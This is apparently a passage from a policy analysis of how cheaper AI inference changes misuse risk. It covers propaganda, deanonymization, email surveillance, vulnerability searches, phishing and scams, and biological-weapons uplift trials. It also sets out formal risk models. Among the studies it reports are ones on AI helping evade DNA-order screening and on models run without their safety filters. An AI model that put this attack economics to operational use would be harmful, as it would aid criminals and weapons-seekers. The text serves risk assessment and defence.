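Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α is how many times faster it is to review a draft than to write one, IC is the inference cost per draft, and p is the share of drafts good enough to use. This is the cost-per-success formula, with each usable post counted as a success. On average, AI became cheaper once about 25% of drafts were usable. If 75% were usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save more than $3 million, about two-thirds of the cost of having people write them.

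Inference was already a small share of the cost of producing propaganda posts with a model in 2023. If reviewing a post is six times faster than writing one, the middle of Musser's range, each draft costs about 7 cents in labour and 1 cent in inference. A 90% cut in inference prices then saves about 11%, while dropping the human check saves almost 90%. Musser also noted that running a large stock of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. The study doesn't estimate the cost per person persuaded, which is presumably what matters to a propagandist, since a usable post may not influence anyone.

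### Identifying and watching people

People who post under a false name often reveal their job, city and interests over the years, and a patient investigator can work out who they are from these details. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether AI could do the same. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave a description of each person to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right.

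Each profile cost between $1 and $4, so a correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6. An attempt required almost nothing else, so this is the clearest case of misuse limited by the price of inference. At those prices, trying to identify 100,000 accounts would cost $100,000 to $400,000, which a government or a large company could afford. After a 90% price cut, it would cost $10,000 to $40,000, which a small group could raise.

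The success rate would be lower for people who try to stay hidden. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their subjects were easier to identify than most, since someone who links to a LinkedIn profile may not care about anonymity. In a harder test, they tried to match Reddit users' posts in one film forum with the same people's posts in others. When they required 99% accuracy, the method found only 2.8% of the matches. People who had written more were much easier to find. At 90% accuracy, the method matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

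Mass surveillance has a similar cost structure for an organisation that already holds the data. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, measured what it costs to search private material for secrets:

- They searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional tool cost $1.50 and found about 300, with many false alarms. Cheap language models cost $60 to $100, and a model found over 600 with few false alarms.
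- A stronger model read the emails of 150 Enron employees and correctly inferred that one of them was having an affair. Covering the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per person.
- Another model went through 680 recordings of Enron's business calls and meetings for at most $15, or about 65 cents per hour of audio, and found three clearly incriminating discussions.
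- A search of a million random images from the web cost about a cent per image and turned up 12 with real financial secrets, which is more than $800 for each one.

These prices are from early 2025. If they have since fallen 5-fold to 10-fold a year, a $3,000 search in May 2025 would have cost about $100 to $270 by November 2026. A state that already records its citizens' calls would save nearly the full amount. A criminal would save a smaller share, because they must first break into someone's computer or phone.

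### Searching for software flaws

Cheaper attempts help an attacker who is searching for something that works, because the attacker can make more of them. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 500. But attempts by the same model are rarely independent. A model that lacks a necessary skill may fail every time, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on AISI's hardest range, and a lower price doesn't help with that.

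Carlini and colleagues ran a small search of this kind. They picked 200 extensions for the Chrome browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for security flaws in the code. The model flagged 54 extensions. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 19 had real flaws, three of them severe. Running the model cost $270 in total, or $14 per real flaw and $90 per severe one.

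These figures leave out the researchers' time. If each check took half an hour at $30 an hour, the 54 checks would cost $810. Inference would then be a quarter of the total, and a 90% cut in its price would save only 22.5%. A model that could check its own findings would save far more than the price cut. The researchers expected later models to do this, and models that break into whole simulated networks, as some did in 2026, must already test whether a flaw is usable. As models take over checking from people, the cost of a search depends more on the price of inference.

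In 2025, Carlini and colleagues judged that attacks on obscure extensions were not yet profitable. They cited an average reward of $501 that companies with millions of users pay for reports of a similar flaw. A flaw that affects a few hundred people is worth much less to a criminal.

### Why small and poor targets become worth attacking

Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker's profit with a simple equation:

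value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

The cost of preparing an attack depends little on how many people use the software. A program with 10,000 users may be easier to break than one with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times easier. Attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software, and little-used programs have been fairly safe despite their poor security. An attacker who spends $1,000 preparing an attack that earns $1 per victim needs 1,000 victims to break even, but only ten if the cost falls to $10. Developers of small programs are also slow to fix flaws. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws they had found to the extensions' developers, only one replied.

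The same reasoning applies to people with little to steal, who were once protected by the cost of a tailored attack. In the phishing example, an attacker who uses emails written individually by an expert loses money unless a successful theft brings in more than about $215. With AI-written emails, the threshold is $11. Most of the protection disappears when the model replaces the expert, and later price cuts remove much less of it.

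Cheap analysis can also raise the profit per victim. Attackers who use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, treat all victims alike because studying each one takes too long. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model could read a victim's messages and photos and choose the most damaging secret to use for blackmail. Cheap models therefore weaken the usual trade-off between attacking many people crudely and attacking a few carefully.

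### What limits attackers once attempts are cheap

When inference costs almost nothing, the profit from misuse depends on the other terms in the formula. Messages must reach people, and accounts must survive moderation. After a 90% price cut, the AI for a phishing email would cost less than half as much as the email's share of the cost of a web domain. In the romance scams, the identity documents used to set up a dating or social media profile often cost $70 to $100, as much as the AI for about 2,000 phishing emails. Squire points out that the delivery scam would also need a marketplace listing, an account that moderators don't delete, and a way to move the money.

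Attackers run short of skilled people too. In the scam compounds, senior staff handle the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep handling this stage. If so, automated chat would prepare more victims than the senior staff could handle, unless the gangs trained more staff for the final stage.

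Victims' attention is also limited. People may grow warier as they receive more fraudulent messages, and Heiding and colleagues caution that the large profits they calculate may last only until people and companies adapt. Filters can also reduce the success rate. In the team's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is too few to show how often it would block real mail. If a filter stops nine attempts in ten, the cost per success rises tenfold, which is enough to cancel a 90% price cut.

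Defenders can also waste attackers' time. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models conversations between scammers and AI decoys that pose as victims. The scammer must keep judging whether the other party is real before putting in more effort, and this takes time. But a scammer who uses AI to chat loses less to each decoy, so decoys are most useful when they take up human time or reveal the accounts scammers use to receive money.

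### Does the price of a model still matter?

Much of the evidence suggests that price already hardly matters, because a query to a frontier model costs cents or dollars and a serious crime can bring in thousands. In the phishing study, 4 cents of AI produced an expected $1.72 of revenue. In Squire's scam, even the 13-cent model cost less than 0.4% of the smaller fee. Victims of romance scams often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. AISI's median cost for a complete attack on its hardest range was $168. For crimes like these, access to a capable model that doesn't refuse matters much more than another price cut.

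The argument fails when it compares the cost of one attempt with the gain from one success, because the attacker also pays for the failures. If an attempt costs $2 and a success brings in $10,000, the model is a minor expense when one attempt in 50 works, but the attacker loses money when fewer than one in 5,000 do. The image search had a success rate this low, with 12 finds in a million attempts.

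Some misuse also earns no money to cover its cost. A stalker, or a government trying to identify anonymous critics, pays for each identification out of a budget, so the price limits how many people they can pursue. Even when a crime is profitable, human labour can still be cheaper than running a model, as the scam compounds reportedly found.

AI can also increase crime in ways other than by lowering its price. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. Current AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, and no single factor explained most of the increase. The estimates come from human experts and from language models simulating experts, and the researchers advise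 against basing decisions on the exact values. But if the overall pattern is right, cheaper attempts alone would account for only part of the added risk.

The cost of running a model therefore mostly doesn't limit crimes that offer large gains and a reasonable chance of success. It still limits bulk misuse that rarely succeeds or brings in no money, but this protection will shrink as models get cheaper.

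## Biological weapons, where the model's price is a small part of the cost

The price of each AI answer limits almost nobody trying to make a biological weapon, because they might need good answers to only a few hundred questions, whereas a phishing campaign needs a new message for every target. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave novices in a laboratory free use of leading AI models for eight weeks. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens, which would cost at most $56 at the standard price of $40 per million output tokens in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Equipment, materials and months of work would cost far more.

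Some capable models are already free. In August 2026, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a new default model. The company classed both models in that release as "High" capability in biology, its category for models that might meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

Safeguards restrict access far more than price does. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names at the same price. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, which has looser ones. An equally capable open-weight model would remove this restriction. The biological risk depends mostly on when such a model becomes available and how much it would help an attacker.

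### Why money did not give Aum Shinrikyo a biological weapon

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had its own laboratories, members with scientific training, and assets often estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. The head of its biological work had studied virology as a graduate student. The cult tried several times to release botulinum toxin and anthrax, with no known deaths. In one case it sprayed a harmless strain of anthrax used in animal vaccines. It got further with chemical weapons, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

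Lack of money did not hold back the cult's biological programme. It is less clear whether an AI adviser would have made the programme succeed. A model might have spotted errors that an outside expert could have explained in writing, but it could not have fixed careless work or made it safe for the cult to seek help openly.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* draws on past cases like these and divides an attack into stages. If every stage must succeed, a model that doubles the chance of success at one stage can at most double the overall chance. Doubling the chance at three stages would raise the overall chance eightfold. GovAI is therefore also concerned about future systems that could coach an attacker through planning and avoiding detection as well as the science.

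### From test scores to laboratory work

The Virology Capabilities Test, the most widely used test in this field, covers practical problems in virology experiments and leaves out overtly hazardous material. Experts averaged about 22% on it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). SecureBio, which developed the test, reported that by April 2026 GPT-5.5 had scored 52%, higher than every expert who had taken it. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September.

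These scores measure a model's knowledge and don't show that a user could carry out an attack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes this limit when it reports results on the same test. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models answered biology questions better than before but still struggled to complete a whole design task, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

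Novices can use some of this knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people without a biology background on written questions or computer tasks from eight test sets. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. But they did worse than the models alone, so some of the models' ability was lost when a novice had to ask the questions and judge the answers.

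Hong and colleagues tested whether the advantage carries over to a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus AI. The AI group used the leading models of mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without a teacher on tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease.

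| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI did not help more people finish the core tasks, but it helped participants get further. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The mid-2025 models might therefore have made no difference or more than doubled the success rate, but a tenfold increase is very unlikely.

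So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The task was easier than a real attempt in one respect, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without getting caught. But participants also had only eight weeks and could not study the tasks at home, which made success harder.

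Wrong advice explains part of the poor result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the DNA assembly task using the participants' notebooks and AI chats. It found that only 29 people in the AI group had used materials and a method that could have worked, whereas the original analysis credited 56 with requesting the right materials. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41% of the 29 and about twice the rate that the original figures implied. The lower rate had made a lack of hand skill look like the main obstacle.

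If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so the trial probably understates how much current models can help novices.

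### What developers have found

Anthropic first switched on its stronger protections against weapons misuse for Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several other developers also added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help. The trial's result is consistent with these precautions.

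Anthropic's later assessments are more worrying. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In August it reported that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find elsewhere.

Developers' studies mostly assess written plans, and trained people seem to gain a good deal from AI in them. In one Anthropic trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, those with AI scored 0.64 on written protocols, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 (no more useful than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time.

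The same assessment found that the model guessed some quantities and overstated how well its designs would work. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others repeated them. Such errors are a serious handicap for a novice, though they would matter less to a trained biologist.

Progress since then has been uneven. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November results from an exercise in planning research on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model still can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that these tests would reveal a sudden jump in capability early enough. MCNAIR reviewed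 the public evidence for Mythos 5.1 and pointed out that Anthropic's assessment depends on labor-intensive tests.

### The dispute over tacit skill

Tacit skill is know-how that people find hard to write down, such as a practised hand or a sense that an experiment is going wrong. Sceptics argue that the need for it keeps the danger low however cheap advice becomes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* supports this view by tracing the troubles of past weapons programmes to poor organisation and expertise that was hard to transfer. Aum's failure fits this account, and so does a finding from the 2025 trial. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does.

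Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, and that large numbers of students and amateurs show these are within reach.

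Most of those students had teachers, however, and over 90% of the novices in the trial failed to complete the core tasks. But the pattern of failure doesn't fit the sceptics' account well either. Growing cells is a standard example of a skill learned through lab practice, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI. Far fewer succeeded at assembling DNA, which depended partly on choices a good adviser could have made for them.

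Both sides can therefore agree that better models will remove some obstacles, but they disagree about whether the remaining ones are enough to stop an attacker. Chan writes in *AI risks from non-state actors* that AI can already help unsophisticated groups develop biological weapons "at an expert level", a claim that goes well beyond what the trial found for 2025 models.

Repeating the trial with current models would provide the most useful evidence. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if the advice became accurate but completion rates stayed near 5%, and weaker if completion rose with each generation of models. A new trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as before, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. A third group, with a human expert answering questions by text, would show how much excellent written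 advice can help.

Researchers also need to test people with some training, who start closer to success and are better at spotting a model's errors. Such people may be the more immediate concern. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which its models helped with research that could support biological weapons development. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that the users were scientists.

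### What forecasters expect

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The increase amounts to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

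Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would imply that the risk is now about 1.5%, but later evidence suggests that the experts gave the test too much weight.

In a second survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Virologists overestimated the most. People had thus overestimated success in the laboratory, though they had been too slow to expect high test scores.

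After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. They did not expect such a result soon, and their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The initial risk estimates varied widely. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, so the medians are a rough guide to opinion, not a measured rate.

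### How much safeguards and DNA screening could help

The experts in the first survey thought that two precautions together could remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers protected their models against attempts to get round safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

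This estimate also depends on frontier models remaining closed. If an open-weight model could give the same help, safeguards on closed models would protect much less. DNA screening would still work, because it applies to a physical order whichever model the buyer used. The supplier checks whether the requested DNA resembles a known danger and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

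Screening has large gaps, though. According to the Belfer Center, US rules improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier, so an attacker can look for one with weak screening. AI could also help people evade screening. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's ability to do this, the model met all the test's criteria for one of ten pathogens. The company doubts that such scores are a good guide to real-world success.

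### Why biological defences take years

A software company can send a security fix to millions of machines within days, though some users are slow to install it. A vaccine has to be designed, tested in people, manufactured and delivered. Regulators approved the first widely tested COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, and many countries waited much longer for enough doses.

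The adaptation buffer helps against known pathogens because governments can stockpile vaccines and drugs before an attack. Work on a vaccine for a new pathogen can't start until somebody identifies the pathogen, so the buffer helps in that case only if governments use it for general preparations, such as spare manufacturing capacity and faster detection. The Belfer Center finds that health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. Building a better monitoring network takes years because it requires equipping laboratories, training staff and persuading many authorities to share data.

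Mandatory DNA screening could come sooner, because the basic methods exist and many suppliers already use them. But legislators must agree on rules and inspectors must enforce them, which takes much longer than the afternoon a developer needs to publish a model's weights. One country's law also does little if buyers can order from a careless supplier in another.

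## How risk grows with the number of people who can run a capability

When a capability gets cheaper, more people can misuse it, but the risk may grow faster or slower than their number. A simple model helps to separate the reasons. Let N be the number of people able to carry out some harmful act, a the chance that any one of them attempts it in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of incidents a year is then

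λ = N × a × s

If incidents happen independently of one another, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − e^(−λ)

Suppose 10,000 people can run a dangerous capability, each has a one-in-100,000 chance of trying to misuse it in a given year, and one attempt in ten works. Then λ, the expected number of incidents that year, is 0.01, and the chance of at least one is about 1%. While λ is this small, doubling the number of people (N) roughly doubles that chance. Once λ is well above 1, at least one incident is likely every year, and adding people mostly increases the number of incidents.

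Price affects N. We assume that the number of people able to pay a cost c is proportional to c^(−α), where α measures how fast that number grows as the cost falls. Halving the cost doubles N if α is 1, but raises it by only 23% if α is 0.3. The table shows the effect of a 45-fold fall in cost, the gap AISI found between Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro on tasks that both always solved. The starting risk and both values of α are illustrative.

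| | Before the fall | After, if α = 1 | After, if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to pay, relative to the start | 1 | 45 | 3.1 |
| Expected incidents a year (λ) | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 1% | 36% | 3% |
| Chance of at least one in ten years | 10% | 99% | 27% |

The result depends heavily on α, which probably varies with the starting price. A fall from $450,000 to $10,000 would let many more people and small groups afford a plan. The fall that AISI found adds hardly anyone, because almost everyone with a computer could already afford the starting price of $12.50 a task.

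The table also assumes that AI is the whole cost of an attempt. If AI is only half the cost, λ rises from 0.01 to about 0.02 even when α is 1.

### Are newcomers as dangerous?

The formula treats everyone who can pay as equally skilled and equally willing to misuse the capability. People who can pay only after a price cut may differ from those who could already pay, and it is hard to predict whether they will be more or less willing. Trained experts often have careers to lose, but someone who has spent years learning a dangerous skill may be more likely to think of using it.

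Newcomers will usually be less skilled than the original actors. In the example with α at 1, suppose the original actors keep their success rate and newcomers succeed a tenth as often. Then λ rises to 0.054 instead of 0.45, and the yearly chance of an incident is 5% instead of 36%. The difference in skill shrinks when AI carries out the whole attack, because everyone who runs the same model gets similar help.

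GovAI made these adjustments to try to turn the results of biological capability tests into a yearly risk. Its report covers individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic, and assumes a future AI that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, the AI would enable another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. A panel of experts would also judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The report then estimates how many people would be able to attack, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people would die. These estimates draw on past cases, interviews, a forecasting survey and comparisons with other rare events.

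In GovAI's central estimate, the number of people able to make such a virus rises about 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about 7-fold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newcomers are less willing to try than the experts. GovAI assumes that, without the AI, a capable biologist with a doctorate is ten times as likely to try as a capable graduate. It also assumes that graduates become twice as willing to try with the AI, which lowers the ratio to five.

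Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if nobody takes further precautions. These figures are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 12.75% for the yearly chance with AI. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and gave a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their estimates are a useful check, but the reviewers had seen GovAI's figures and may have stayed close to them.

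The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues also expected risk to grow more slowly than the number of capable people. They put the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak at 0.3% if 5% of novices in a future trial completed the core laboratory tasks, and at 1.3% if 50% did. A tenfold increase in successful novices therefore raised their risk estimate about fourfold. The survey's definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, so these figures are not directly comparable with GovAI's.

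### Repeated attempts, copying and limited targets

In the examples so far, each actor makes one attempt a year. When attempts get cheaper, an actor with a fixed budget can make more of them. In the example with α at 0.3, if each actor made 45 times as many attempts, λ would rise to 1.4 and the yearly chance to 76%, even though the number of actors only tripled.

That is close to a worst case, since repeated attempts with one model often fail for the same reason and attackers run short of other resources. Murray and colleagues found that the number of attempts per attacker was not the main source of change in any of their nine models of cyberattacks. The reasons given for the estimates included a greater risk of being caught and a lack of the necessary infrastructure.

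Actors also copy one another. If λ is the expected number of incidents without copying, and each incident inspires r more on average, with r less than 1, the expected total is λ ÷ (1 − r). When r is 0.5, copying doubles the expected number of incidents. Copying doesn't change the chance of at least one incident, because there is nothing to copy until the first has happened. But it makes incidents cluster, so a few quiet years are weaker evidence of low danger than they would be if incidents were independent.

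Attempts that rely on a shared tool tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new tool works, in which case it leads to 4.5 incidents a year on average, and a 90% chance that it never works. The expected number of incidents per year is still 0.45, but the chance of any incident is about 10%, instead of 36% if incidents were independent. If the tool does work, defenders might stop many attacks at once by blocking it.

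Attackers can also run out of new targets. If they choose at random among 1,000 companies, 100 successful attacks hit about 95 different companies, and 4,500 hit about 989. The number of victims rises only about tenfold while the number of attacks rises 45-fold. This limit matters for common crimes such as ransomware but not for an attack that might happen once in a century. It weakens as costs fall, since smaller targets become worth attacking.

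A count of incidents is a poor measure of harm when a few of them cause most of the damage. Suppose that out of every 100 incidents, 99 cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion. The average is about $11 million, and the $1 billion disaster accounts for 91% of it. With five incidents a year, a disaster would happen about once in 20 years, so ten years of records would probably not include one. If new attackers raised the number to 50 incidents a year, a disaster would happen about every two years. This estimate assumes newcomers are as likely as existing attackers to cause a disaster, which may be wrong if most of them attempt small frauds.

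### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Even if almost nobody is willing to cause mass harm, a large enough population may contain someone who is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this point in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he considers what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from everyday materials. Most people would never have done so, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would have wanted mass destruction even if they died too.

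If each person has a chance q of belonging to this group, a population of N people contains at least one such person with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

If each person independently has a one in ten million chance of misusing a capability, the probability that at least one does is 0.01% among a thousand people and 63% among ten million. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies become much better at preventing individual attacks and at governing themselves globally. His argument doesn't require that anyone has already invented a technology that would do this.

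GovAI's assumptions show how small the individual rates may be. Its three groups of potential attackers contain about 220 million people. If all of them could make a dangerous virus and nobody stopped them, GovAI's assumed rates for its AI scenario would produce about five attempts a year. One in five attempts would start an epidemic, so there would be about one a year. GovAI predicts far fewer, because in its central estimate fewer than a million people are able to attack. The rates are also guesses based on very few cases, and they may not hold for so large a population.

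The main objection is that a willing person can cause a catastrophe only if they are also competent and a single success is enough to overwhelm society's defences. Aum Shinrikyo was willing to use biological weapons, but its attempts failed. Cheap AI weakens the competence part of this objection wherever a model can supply the missing skill. But vaccines, software fixes and police work can still lower the success rate as the number of capable people grows, even though no defence works against the weapon Bostrom imagines.

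The possible remedies are also dangerous. Bostrom describes near-universal surveillance that could stop individual attackers, but acknowledges that a government could use it for tyranny. A society would therefore need good evidence that such a technology was coming before accepting the remedy, and the argument itself can't provide it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Wider access can also lead to harm when everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing dangerous research. Each member goes ahead if they estimate that the action would do more good than harm.

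Suppose an action is harmful, any member of a group can take it alone, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone, so the chance that somebody acts rises from 5% with one member to 23% with five and 92% with fifty.

The publication of model weights fits this pattern well. As training gets cheaper, more developers will have to decide whether to publish the weights of a dangerous model, and such a model becomes public if even one of them decides that publishing is safe. That developer need not be careless, since a large enough group will probably include someone who makes an honest mistake.

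Bostrom and colleagues recommend that members of such a group defer to its collective judgement, for instance by acting only if a majority would. The main objection is that this would also stop people from doing good things that the majority wrongly opposes. A security researcher may be right to reveal a flaw that every affected company would rather keep quiet. Deference makes most sense when an action is irreversible and its possible harm is much greater than its possible benefit.

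The calculation also overstates the curse when developers share information. Fifty developers who read the same safety tests will tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance that at least one of them errs is lower than if they judged independently. If they share their results before deciding, the most optimistic developer may also learn why the others are worried.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

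For their nine models, Murray and colleagues, a team led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, used a fuller version of the incident formula:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One of their models covers ransomware attacks by skilled criminal groups on small and medium-sized businesses. Its baseline without AI is 10 groups that each make 200 attempts a year. About 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim roughly $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The expected loss is therefore about $102 million a year. The success rate is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, so modest improvements at several steps can raise it a great deal.

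The team checked this starting point against an estimate of total ransom payments. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as the members of these groups, victims would pay about $600 million in ransoms a year, which is fairly close to the $813 million that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated for 2024.

There was no comparable evidence for the effect of AI, so the team relied on expert judgement. It asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that attackers had an AI model able to solve a particular task from one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and to estimate what each number in the formula would become. Nine of the 43 experts it approached took part. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and estimated again. The ransomware model alone required 50 sets of estimates from each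 expert.

Repeating this for all nine models would have taken too long, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce estimates in the role of five different experts and used human experts only for the ransomware model. For that model, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger rise in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

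A computer then drew values from these estimates many thousands of times to produce a range of possible losses. For the ransomware model with AI at the level of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates gave a 90% range from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. A government can't work out how much to spend on defence from a range that wide.

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine models, with the largest proportional increase for phishing by amateurs. In the ransomware models, AI noticeably increased the number of groups attacking small companies but had little effect on the number attacking large ones. Across all nine models, however, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, so the study only partly supports the idea that cheap AI mainly helps beginners.

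Expected losses fell in two models, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools available in 2025 could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the fall, however, came from the way the team combined the estimates. For quantities, it calculated the average as

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

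Suppose the original values are 0, 10 and 200, which average 40. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to 5–25, the average drops to about 12. Claude often narrowed the ranges, so expected losses could fall even when it did not predict that attacks would become less effective. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

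The method has another weakness that matters for cheap AI. It adjusts the current number of attacks, so it can't estimate the risk from a group that has never attempted a certain kind. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs who attack the control systems of a uranium plant. The current number of such attackers is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. To estimate this risk, someone would have to guess how many amateurs would try once they were able to.

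### Putting access into the estimate

The nine models assume that attackers have full use of the AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to account for how a developer releases an AI model. It multiplies the expected harm by an exposure factor. This factor is 1 when anyone can use the model through a public service, lower when only vetted customers can use it, and potentially higher than 1 when the weights are public.

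One example starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. A publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview would add an estimated $67.9 billion, about 73% of it from phishing, business email fraud and common malware. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public availability.

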